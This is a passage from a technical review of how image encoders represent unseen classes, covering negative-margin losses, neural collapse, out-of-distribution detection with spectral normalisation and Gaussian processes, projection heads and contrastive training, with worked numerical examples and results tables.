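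The proof also uses the same P^s before and after the margin changes, so it explains why a larger margin harms a class that is already split, but not why a larger margin would split a class. The evidence that it does is the experiment with digits.

Among the 36 mini-ImageNet classes not used in training, accuracy was lower for those with a smaller P^s. Most groups of classes also did best with a negative margin. This fits the explanation, but classes whose examples scatter may also be harder for other reasons, such as more varied photographs.

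### What happened to accuracy

The next table compares an ordinary cosine softmax, label smoothing, and a margin of −0.3. It shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 on tasks with five mini-ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on one or five examples per class. For the known classes, they used photographs from outside the training set.

| Training | Known, one example | Known, five examples | New, one example | New, five examples |
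|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | 85.5 | 93.7 | 59.5 | 78.9 |
| Label smoothing | 88.9 | 93.9 | 58.0 | 75.9 |
| Margin of −0.3 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 63.7 | 81.6 |

With one example, the negative margin lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on known classes and raised it by 4.2 on new ones. Label smoothing had the opposite effect, in line with what Kornblith and colleagues found on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues used these new classes to choose their settings, which may exaggerate the gain. But on 20 other classes they had kept for testing, a negative margin still raised accuracy from 54.5 to 60.3 per cent with one example and from 75.7 to 80.1 per cent with five.

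More negative is not always better. Accuracy on new classes rose as the margin fell below zero, reached a peak, and then declined.

The negative margin did not help more when the new classes were further from the training classes. When Liu and colleagues trained on some bird species and tested on others, it raised one-example accuracy from 66.4 to 69.2 per cent. When they trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on bird species, accuracy rose only from 43.0 to 44.5 per cent, which is within the margins of error. Scattering is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that encoders do badly on distant classes. If an encoder merges two bird species completely, a slightly looser embedding would do little to separate them.

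The results also don't show that tighter known classes always scatter new ones. Goldblum and colleagues improved accuracy on new mini-ImageNet classes with a penalty that made known classes tighter, whereas a negative margin makes them looser. Both changes may reduce overfitting in some other way, and neither study compared the two methods on the same network.

The negative margin stayed ahead from one labelled example per class up to 300, but its advantage shrank as examples were added. This makes sense if examples of a new class are scattered among the known classes. A single labelled robin might land among the terriers, leaving the classifier with no example of the robins that land among the spaniels. With 300 labelled robins, the classifier has examples from both places.

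### Why scattering can limit accuracy

No number of examples can resolve an exact overlap, though. Suppose every photograph lands at one of two points, P and Q, and two new classes, A and B, are equally common:

| Class | At P | At Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 80% |

The best rule labels everything at P as A and everything at Q as B. It is right for 60 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B, so its accuracy is 70 per cent. No classifier that uses only the embedding can do better, because it can't distinguish photographs at the same point. The limit would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing, if both classes landed entirely at P, and 100 per cent if all of A landed at P and all of B at Q.

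In the last case, both new classes have collapsed onto known ones but remain separable from each other. A measure of how close new images are to known classes doesn't distinguish this case from the one where both classes land at P. Scattering is not harmful in itself either. If A were split between P and Q but B landed at a third point, a classifier could still separate A from B perfectly.

A task with few classes may hide the problem. Suppose all examples of each new class land on one of 64 known classes, chosen at random. With five new classes, there is an 85 per cent chance that they all land on different known classes. But if 98 new car models land at random on 98 known ones, only about 62 of the known models receive any, and accuracy can't exceed about 63 per cent. Real classes don't land at random, and similar ones are more likely to land together. Still, this overlap may be one reason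 why accuracy is often higher in five-class tests than in tests with many similar classes.

### When several prototypes help

The nearest-mean rule can misclassify examples of a class with separate groups, such as the mallards, even if the class overlaps with no other. Suppose half of A's examples are at 0 on a line and half are at 10, while all of B's are at 4. The mean of A is 5, so the examples of A at 0 are closer to B's mean than to A's. The rule assigns them to B, and its accuracy is 75 per cent if the classes are the same size. With two prototypes for A, at 0 and 10, the accuracy is 100 per cent.

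Several prototypes can also help with the 60/40 example above if P and Q are small clusters rather than exact points. Let P be at (0, 0) and Q at (10, 0), and suppose the second coordinate is 0 for A and 0.2 for B. The class means are (4, 0) and (8, 0.2), so the nearest-mean rule still assigns everything near P to A and everything near Q to B, and is 70 per cent accurate. If each class has one prototype near P and another near Q, every photograph is closest to a prototype of its own class. A linear probe can also separate the classes perfectly using only the second coordinate.

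If the second coordinate is 0 for both classes, the extra prototypes lie exactly on top of each other and the limit of 70 per cent applies again. More prototypes can represent variation that remains in the embedding, but they can't restore what the encoder removed.

Each extra prototype also requires labelled examples from the part of the class it represents. Only 20 per cent of B lies near P, so there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that five labelled examples of B include none from there. The ornithologist would then have no prototype for that part of the class.

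### Which new classes merge?

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory in which two new classes stay apart if they fall on different training classes and merge if they fall on the same one.

The simplest case has two training classes, such as terriers and spaniels. Let β be half the difference between the mean terrier image and the mean spaniel image, with each image written as a vector. For a new class with mean image μ, the sign of β·μ shows whether the class falls on the terrier or the spaniel side, and the magnitude shows how strongly. If we keep only the first term of what the network learns, the features of an image x are proportional to (β·x)a, where a is a fixed random vector.

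If β·μ is 3 for wrens and −2 for sparrows, the two species' features point in opposite directions, whereas values of 3 and 2 make them point in the same direction. Moving β·μ farther from zero makes the features within a class more alike, but it separates the two species only when the signs differ. If β·μ is close to zero for both, training on these dogs contributes almost nothing to the features, which depend mainly on the network's random starting weights.

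Yoo and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product, so two classes can "merge" without having identical features. Classes with values of 3 and 9 count as poorly separated because their features point the same way. Cosine distance doesn't distinguish them either, but Euclidean distance could, since one class's features are three times as long as the other's. In this simplified version, the learned features become identical only when the two values are equal.

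The theory covers a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss. It assumes that the number of training images, the size of each image and the width of the network all grow in proportion. The results about pairs of new classes also assume that the training data form two round Gaussian clusters. Yoo and colleagues derive formulas for the similarities and evaluate them numerically to find the trends. Neural collapse takes much longer training than one step, but simulations with more steps and layers showed similar trends.

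They also ran four experiments on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing. Three of these tested a broader prediction, that encoders do better on new classes when the training classes resemble them. The first trained and tested encoders on different combinations of these subjects, and the prediction held in 29 of 32 comparisons. A ResNet-18 with random starting weights found the right neighbour for 27.0 per cent of new cars after training on other cars, but only 14.1 per cent after training on birds. In one exception, a ResNet-50 did better on new birds after training on products (9.8 per cent) than after training on other birds (6.6 per cent). Adding all of ImageNet's classes to the training data offered no clear advantage over adding only the related ones.

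The fourth experiment tested merging more directly. Yoo and colleagues found new classes that fell on the same training class, removed the duplicates from the test, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of classes at random. Removing the duplicates gave better results in 83 per cent of cases. The share of images with a correct nearest neighbour was 2.31 percentage points higher on average, but the difference ranged from −6.04 to +12.71.

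This supports the theory only modestly. Two species that fall on the same dog breed probably look alike, and removing one of them would make the test easier for almost any encoder. A stronger test would keep the new classes fixed and train two encoders with different labels, so that the same two species fall on one known class in the first encoder and on two in the second.

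## Does tighter clustering of known classes help detect new ones?

Tighter clustering helps detect new classes only if examples of those classes land outside the known clusters. Detecting that a photograph shows no known class is a different task from recognising what it shows. Suppose an encoder trained on dog breeds maps every bird to the same point, far from all the dogs. A simple rule can then flag every bird as new, but no classifier can use the embedding to tell a wren from a sparrow. If wrens instead land among the terriers and sparrows among the spaniels, a classifier can separate the two species, but the embedding doesn't distinguish them from dogs.

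### Scores, thresholds and errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and accepts the input as familiar if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. The score can be the highest class probability, the closeness to the nearest class mean, or the density of training embeddings nearby. Another common choice, the energy score, combines the classifier's scores s_k for the known classes:

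S(x) = log Σ_k exp(s_k)

With three breeds, class scores of 8, 1 and 1 have a log-sum-exp of about 8.0, and scores of 2, 1 and 1 have a log-sum-exp of about 2.6. A photograph that matches no breed well therefore tends to get a low value.

The usual error measure is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when λ is set so that it accepts 95 per cent of known inputs. If it accepts 95 of 100 dog photographs (known) and 40 of 100 bird photographs (novel), the detection error is 40 per cent. A detector that scored inputs at random would accept 95 per cent of both, so the error for guessing is 95 per cent, not 50.

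Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one. Guessing gives 0.5. The same detector can look good on one measure and poor on the other. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92, but the detector still accepts 36 per cent of novel inputs.

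### Collapse and detection across layers

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan) compared the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For each layer, it measured neural collapse, the error in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and the error of a probe trained on new classes. Layers with stronger collapse had lower detection errors (R = 0.77) and higher probe errors (R = −0.60). The signs look reversed because the measure of collapse gets smaller as classes tighten.

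These correlations reflect how the layers rank more than how well they perform. Before calculating the correlations, Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. A layer could therefore score 0 and still accept most novel images. Later layers also differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of collapse.

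### A spread-out encoder and a collapsed projector

Harun and colleagues concluded that one embedding can't work well for both detecting new classes and learning them, and built a network with two. The encoder's embedding is used to learn new classes. It feeds a small projector, whose output is used to detect new classes and classify known ones.

To keep the encoder's embeddings spread out, they added a penalty based on the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the training batch:

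−(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z_n − z_i‖

Here z_n is the embedding of image n, scaled to length one, and N is the number of images in the batch. A nearest neighbour at distance 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at distance 0.01 adds 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as two embeddings merge. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes contains about five images per class, so an image's nearest neighbour often belongs to the same class. When it does, the penalty directly opposes collapse.

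The projector has two layers with weights arranged in the simplex pattern that neural collapse tends to produce. The researchers froze these weights throughout training and scaled the projector's output to length one. They also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

The table shows errors in per cent, so lower is better. The last two columns are averages over eight other image datasets.

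| Network and embedding | Known classes | Transfer | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 12.18 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17, new encoder | 15.52 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17, new projector | 12.62 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 15.38 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
| ResNet-18, new encoder | 20.14 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet-18, new projector | 16.14 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 31.78 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
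| ViT-Tiny, new encoder | 33.94 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny, new projector | 32.04 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three networks, the projector detected novel images better than the encoder but transferred worse. Even the best projector accepted about two thirds of the novel images as known, and the one in ViT-Tiny accepted five out of six. The ordinary VGG17 did no better than guessing, and the ordinary ResNet-18 did slightly worse.

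Some of the "novel" images may have shown known classes. One of the eight datasets, ImageNet-R, contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which may include some of the 100 known ones. Accepting a drawing of a known class as known isn't obviously a mistake.

The design improved transfer by 7.7 points in VGG17 but by only 0.05 in ViT-Tiny. Even the gain in VGG17 isn't clearly due to the penalty. Restoring batch normalisation while keeping the rest of the design raised the transfer error from 41.85 to 51.96 per cent, worse than in the ordinary network.

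The evidence for the projector is more direct. A projector with trainable weights produced less collapse than the frozen one and had a higher detection error, 74.0 per cent compared with 65.1. Removing the scaling to length one also weakened collapse and raised the error to 68.9 per cent.

Other results in the same paper show that more collapse doesn't always mean better detection. A one-layer projector collapsed slightly more than the standard two-layer version, measured by within-class variation, but accepted 87.4 per cent of novel images as known. A wider projector collapsed even more and accepted 69.7 per cent. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 were also more collapsed than the new encoders but were worse at detecting novel images.

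In this comparison, a simple detection score works better on the projector's output, while a simple probe for new classes works better on the encoder's embedding. This doesn't prove that detection and transfer need separate embeddings. The projector computes its output from the encoder's embedding alone, so the output can't contain any information about novelty that the embedding lacks. Anyone who has the encoder's embedding could apply the same frozen projector and get the same detection score.

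### When novel inputs land inside a cluster

A detector based on distance or density cannot flag a novel input that has the same embedding as a known one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, whose toy example of feature collapse appears in the first section, traced this failure to a training objective that encourages it.

They studied networks in which a Gaussian process replaces the usual classifier. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from similarities between inputs. With a suitable similarity function, its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In their networks, the similarities come from the encoder's embeddings, so this distance is measured in the embedding space.

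The training loss for such a model includes a complexity penalty, log |K + σ²I|. Here K is the matrix of similarities between training embeddings, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and the bars denote the determinant. For two training images with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². If σ² is 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 when the embeddings are far apart (k = 0), −0.92 when k is 0.9, and −1.56 when they coincide (k = 1). The encoder can therefore lower the loss by moving embeddings together, as long as the model still fits the labels.

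This argument is about training images, but it extends to novel ones because an encoder that compresses differences along one direction for dogs may do the same for birds. If wrens differ from terriers mainly along that direction, the encoder places the wrens among the terriers, and the Gaussian process assigns them low uncertainty.

The unconstrained model described in the first section distinguished photographs from house numbers no better than chance, but another unconstrained model with nearly the same accuracy reached an AUROC of 0.876. An ordinary wide ResNet, the architecture of the constrained models, scored 0.932 without a constraint or a Gaussian process, so much of the improvement to 0.96 may have come from the architecture.

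### Encoders that preserve distances

The usual remedy is to train the encoder so that inputs that differ keep different embeddings. For any two inputs x and x′, the distance between their embeddings should satisfy

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from merging. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the embedding far.

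Residual networks such as ResNet make it easier to preserve distances between inputs because each block adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the distance after the block is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance before it. Spectral normalisation keeps the correction within this bound by shrinking a layer's weight matrix whenever its largest singular value exceeds a chosen limit.

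The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If α is 0.5, a distance of 1 can end up anywhere between about 0.0002 and 130 after 12 blocks. Researchers also often use a looser limit than the theorem allows. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on the singular values to 3 to preserve accuracy, and point out that the layers that reduce image resolution don't satisfy the lower limit. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) found that distances are still approximately preserved when the limit exceeds 1, but only for the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its broad shapes and shading. The result may therefore not cover fine details, such as the streaks on a sparrow's breast.

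Which distance the encoder preserves also matters. Shifting a photograph of a wren by a few pixels can change many pixel values without changing the bird. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, therefore assume a distance that reflects meaning. They argue that the two limits together push the encoder towards such a distance, though the inequality alone doesn't ensure this.

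The SNGP method combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. It rests on the result that, if nothing is known about the labels of inputs from outside the training domain, the safest prediction in the worst case is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. The classifier's weight is the probability that the input comes from the training domain, and the equal probabilities get the remaining weight. Suppose a classifier for ten dog breeds is 90 per cent sure of "beagle", but the photograph has only a 20 per cent chance of coming from the training domain. The average gives beagle a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

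Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested each part of SNGP separately. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, another detection measure, where 1 is perfect. The score from random guessing depends on the mix of known and novel inputs, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The first three columns use a wide ResNet. The last uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to detect requests outside the 150 services it had learned to recognise.

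| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Requests (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.880 |

The combination did best in every column and also beat an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Preserving distances is of limited value if the last layer doesn't use them. Spectral normalisation alone made no difference in the third column and lowered the score for BERT.

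Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that the design of the last layer doesn't need to change for training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each known class. It counts an input as novel if its embedding has a low density under the combined Gaussians. The classifier's own probabilities show whether a familiar input is ambiguous. For example, a dog that could be either a beagle or a basset hound is close to the training data but also close to the boundary between the two breeds. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) likewise treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as complementary measures.

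Mukhoti and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation and scored inputs by their density in the embedding. Compared with an ordinary network scored by its class probabilities, this raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.944 to 0.979 and against CIFAR-100 from 0.894 to 0.913. When they removed spectral normalisation and kept the density score, the AUROCs were 0.961 and 0.909, so the density score alone accounts for about half of the first gain and most of the second.

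Spectral normalisation mattered more in one other test, where it raised the density score's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.831 for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against Tiny-ImageNet. It made no difference when the network was tested against images of house numbers. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, did clearly worse with the density score in all of these tests. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may do more than spectral normalisation to prevent feature collapse.

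The method did much worse on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC was 0.594 for a ResNet-50 and 0.632 for a wider version, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The networks' class probabilities were almost useless for detection, with an AUROC of about 0.505.

Good detection also doesn't make a network's confidence reliable. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* compared several methods in this family and found that they detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated as the data gradually shifted. For example, a network may correctly flag a bird as OOD but still be overconfident when it classifies a beagle in fog.

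### How tight clusters can both help and fail

Researchers have reported better detection of new classes from both distance preservation and neural collapse, even though the two seem to be opposite remedies. If L₁ is above zero, two different photographs of beagles can't share an embedding, so exact collapse is impossible. Both can help because detection depends on how far novel inputs are from the clusters relative to the size of the clusters, and each can improve this ratio.

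A calculation shows where collapse stops helping. Suppose 40 per cent of bird photographs land inside the dog clusters, spread out exactly as the dogs are, and the other 60 per cent lie one unit from the nearest breed's mean. Along the line to the mean, each breed's embeddings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To accept 95 per cent of dogs, the detector has to accept everything within 1.96 units of a breed's mean. It therefore accepts all the birds outside the clusters and 95 per cent of those inside, so its error, the share of birds it accepts as dogs, is 98 per cent.

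If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.196 units and the detector rejects the 60 per cent of birds outside the clusters. The error drops to 38 per cent, but further tightening cannot lower it, because the other 40 per cent still pass at the same rate as dogs. If the same training also raises the share of birds inside the clusters to 80 per cent, the error is 76 per cent.

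Tight clusters therefore help only to the extent that novel inputs fall outside them. This can't be taken for granted, since most of the unseen car models in the previous section landed very close to a training picture. Novel inputs are more likely to fall outside the clusters when their classes look very different from the known ones, which may be why the detectors above did better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100. Harun and colleagues did not report what share of their novel images landed inside known clusters, so it is unclear how much of the projector's remaining error further collapse could remove.

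### Detecting what is missing

An encoder can support good detection without representing anything about the new class. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors built on deep classifiers succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. If the known classes are dog breeds, a wren and a sparrow both get low scores for every breed because they lack features such as floppy ears and a muzzle. The detector flags both birds, but the embedding may contain nothing that distinguishes one from the other.

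The hypothesis fits the projector's better detection and worse transfer. It also predicts that a detector will mistakenly accept new classes when familiar features are present. The detector is likely to accept a photograph of a wren beside a beagle, because all the familiar features are there, and it might also accept a fox, because foxes share many features with dogs.

*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze et al., 2021) found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones, across architectures and training losses. But accuracy can improve without tighter clustering. As the third section described, stronger data augmentation made an ImageNet classifier more accurate and left its class separation almost unchanged. The finding therefore does not show that tighter clusters help detect new classes.

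Experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues partly support this finding. Using only class probabilities to detect new classes, a VGG-16 with 93.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.858 against images of house numbers, and a wide ResNet with 96.0 per cent accuracy had an AUROC of 0.944. But on ImageNet-O, the wider ResNet was two percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on known classes and no better at detecting new ones from class probabilities.

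Differences in method can also affect detection more than small differences in accuracy do. Harun and colleagues' new ResNet-18 was slightly less accurate on known classes than the ordinary one, but its detection error was almost 28 points lower. Accuracy on known classes is a reasonable first guide when comparing similar classifiers, but it can't replace a test on novel inputs.

These experiments provide little evidence about the largest pretrained encoders. Of the models tested, only BERT was pretrained on a large general dataset. The transformers that Harun and colleagues used in 2025 had about 6 million and 22 million parameters and learned from about 127,000 images. Mukhoti and colleagues thought that contrastive training on very large datasets might also produce embeddings that suit density scores, but they did not test this. The meaning of "novel" also changes for an encoder trained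 as broadly as CLIP. Its training data probably included many images of wrens, so a detector that flags wrens as novel has to compare them with the user's list of dog breeds rather than with all of that data.

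## What training choices preserve information for unseen classes?

An encoder keeps more information about unseen classes when part of its training rewards it for representing differences that the class labels ignore. Another approach is to let the last layers discard those differences and then remove those layers. Both have improved results on new classes, often with little harm to results on the known ones. But some of the largest gains were measured against an unusually weak baseline, and many tests use new classes that are closely related to the known ones.

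### A loss term that keeps classmates apart

Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Its loss is lowest when every class has shrunk to a single point, so it can merge beagle puppies with adult beagles. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, counteract this by adding a term that pushes images of the same class apart. With embeddings of length one and the similarity s(a, b) = exp(h(a)·h(b)/τ), the loss for one photograph x is

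(1 − α)·L_sup + α·L_within

L_sup = −(average over p) log [ s(x, p) / (s(x, p) + Σ_n s(x, n)) ]

L_within = −log [ s(x, x̃) / Σ_p s(x, p) ]

Here p runs over the other photographs in the batch of the same class as x, n runs over photographs of other classes, x̃ is a randomly altered copy of x, and α sets the balance. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains one other beagle. L_within is 0 if the altered copy and the other beagle both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to x, and it falls to −0.8 if the other beagle's similarity drops to 0.5.

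The weight α has to be neither too small nor too large. For two classes, Chen and colleagues analysed arrangements in which each class occupies two points, at an angle θ on either side of its collapsed position. Up to α = 2/3, the best arrangement of this kind is still full collapse. Just above 2/3, the best angle satisfies

sin²θ = (τ/2) · ln[(3α − 1)/(3 − 3α)]

With τ at 0.5 and α at 0.7, θ is about 13 degrees, so the two halves of a class are about 26 degrees apart. If α is too large, each class spreads over the whole sphere and the classes mix. In simulations with τ at 0.5, classes collapsed at α = 0.6, split roughly as the formula predicts at 0.7, and spread evenly over the whole space at 0.8.

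Spreading out a class's embeddings doesn't by itself place similar images close together. If an encoder could place any photograph anywhere, photographs of a puppy and an adult beagle could swap embeddings without changing the loss. Requiring altered copies of each photograph to land near the original makes such arbitrary arrangements less likely. Altered copies of similar photographs usually resemble one another, so similar photographs tend to end up close together.

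Chen and colleagues trained transformers on broad labels, froze them, and fitted linear probes for the finer classes within those labels. The column headings give the number of broad and fine classes, and the values are the percentage accuracy on the fine classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (2 → 10) | CIFAR-100 (20 → 100) | TinyImageNet (67 → 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.1 | 54.2 | 44.4 |
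| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| With the within-class term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
| With the term and an autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive, each image its own class | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |

The within-class term raised accuracy by 25.3 points on CIFAR-10, where the only broad labels were "animal" and "vehicle", but by just 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on TinyImageNet. Without the altered copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.7 per cent, lower than without the term.

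Accuracy on the known classes (the broad labels) rose from 96.5 to 98.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2 to 78.3 per cent on CIFAR-100.

The 25-point gain is less impressive when compared with the other rows. Ordinary cross-entropy was already 19 points ahead of supervised contrastive learning on CIFAR-10. The method in the last row, which drops the supervised contrastive part and contrasts individual images, did slightly better than the combined loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None of the contrastive encoders in the table trained entirely without labels, because they all also had a cross-entropy classifier for the broad labels. In a smaller test on bird species, the within-class term lowered accuracy from 7.8 to 7.5 per cent.

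The autoencoder is a second network that compresses each photograph and then reconstructs it, so its embedding must keep details that the class labels don't cover. Chen and colleagues also trained it with a classification loss and joined its embedding to the first one. On CIFAR-10, this labelled autoencoder reached 71.4 per cent and a plain autoencoder 41.4, a 30-point difference that they credit to the use of labels. But a network trained with cross-entropy alone reached 71.1 per cent, so reconstruction may have contributed almost nothing. It seems to have contributed more on CIFAR-100, where the labelled autoencoder reached 62.9 per cent and cross-entropy alone 54.2.

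These experiments only test whether an encoder keeps subclasses that were present in training under a broader label. Separating classes that were absent from training is harder, as when an encoder trained on dogs is tested on sparrows. Lower softmax temperatures, negative margins, and random swaps of positive and negative examples also cluster the known classes less tightly, and researchers have tested these methods on unseen classes.

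### A head that takes the collapse

A projection head is a set of extra layers that researchers place before the classifier and discard after training. Without a head, the classifier is linear and can't tighten a loose cluster, so training can only produce tight clusters by changing the encoder's embeddings. With a head, the extra layers can do the tightening, and the encoder's embeddings can stay more varied. The loss still doesn't reward this variety, but it pushes the encoder less strongly to remove it.

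*Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (2021) describes a simple design that adds two fully connected layers between a ResNet-50 encoder and its classifier. The first layer maps the embedding's 2,048 numbers to 4,096. After a normalisation step and a nonlinearity, the second layer maps those to 256. The classifier uses the 256 numbers, but later tasks use only the encoder.

In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with heads of different depths. They used multi-crop augmentation, which takes one large and eight small crops of each photograph. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes on 13 other datasets. Their transfer score is the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) across datasets, where p is the accuracy on one dataset, so 50 per cent accuracy corresponds to a score of 0.

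| Training (all with multi-crop) | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer score | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax, no head | 79.7 | 0.25 | 56 |
| Cosine softmax, one hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 | 76 |
| Cosine softmax, two hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 | 79 |
| Cosine softmax, three hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 | 79 |
| Plain softmax, no head | 78.9 | 1.23 | 77 |

Plain softmax is a fairer baseline for judging the head than the first row, cosine softmax without a head, which transferred badly in the experiments of Kornblith and colleagues. The head appears to greatly improve transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy only when compared with that row. Plain softmax without a head transferred better than cosine softmax with a one-layer head. Compared with plain softmax, the deeper heads improved the equivalent accuracy by only one or two points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3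 to 1.4 points.

A shallow head may not help at all. When Sariyildiz and colleagues reproduced the 2021 design and added multi-crop, it scored 1.19, slightly less than plain softmax without a head. They trained each configuration only once, so such small differences may be due to chance.

Training with a head changed the encoder's embeddings as expected from the mechanism. Images of the same ImageNet class were farther apart, fewer values were close to zero, and the variance was spread more evenly across directions. Multi-crop also improved transfer, but it moved images of the same known class closer together. Spreading out the images within each known class is therefore one way to improve transfer, but it is not required.

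### Reading an earlier layer

Discarding a head after training means using the output of an earlier layer. Fitting the new classifier to a middle layer does the same for a network that has no head. This doesn't reduce accuracy on the known classes, because the full network can still classify them. Choosing the layer, however, requires labelled examples of the new classes.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the late layers compress. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted linear probes to every layer, using eight other datasets for each network. They measured how much performance each network retained by dividing the accuracy at the last layer before the classifier by the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60 per cent and the last one 45, the network has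 retained 75 per cent.

In 39 of the 64 networks, less than 80 per cent was retained on average, so an earlier layer would have been clearly better. Only four networks retained 95 per cent or more. The measure is slightly biased towards finding a loss, because the best of many layers will be ahead partly by luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Of eight widely used encoders trained on the full ImageNet, most showed no loss in the late layers, and the two ResNet-50s showed a small one. The sharp decline that Masarczyk and colleagues found in networks trained on small images is therefore a poor guide to larger encoders, for which using an earlier layer may help little.

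The architecture can also prevent some of the loss. Harun and colleagues found that an 11-layer version of VGG retained 89.2 per cent, while a 17-layer version retained 69.4 per cent. In another comparison, removing the first two steps that shrink the image inside the network raised the share retained from 64.9 to 84.4 per cent and also improved accuracy on the known classes. That comparison used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where early shrinking removes detail that is already scarce.

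### More classes and more varied images

An encoder trained on more classes has to represent more distinctions, and some of these may also separate new classes. Harun and colleagues (2024) used the same number of training images (10,000) throughout, divided among 10, 50, or 100 ImageNet classes. With more classes, the late layers lost much less of their accuracy on other datasets. Increasing the images per class from 100 to 700, with the number of classes fixed at 100, had a relatively small effect.

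This is better evidence than a comparison between a small dataset and a large one, where the number of images also changes. But the experiment used only one architecture and small images, and the results of Yoo and colleagues suggest that the choice of classes may matter as much as their number. The loss of accuracy on the known classes is hard to quantify, because 70 per cent accuracy is much harder to achieve with 100 classes than with ten.

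Going from 10 to 100 ImageNet classes adds new kinds of object, whereas replacing "dog" with "beagle" and "poodle" labels the same photographs in more detail. In theory, finer labels should help, because they raise the K − 1 limit on dimensions. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that supervised contrastive learning lost the most when there were only two broad labels. But their datasets differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to label the same photographs at several levels of detail. Finer labels also cost more to collect, and they preserve only the distinctions included in the labels.

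Augmentation adds variety to the training data without new labels. Harun and colleagues compared 256 pairs of results that differed only in whether training used random crops and horizontal flips. With augmentation, the share of performance retained at the last layer rose from 64.3 to 78.4 per cent.

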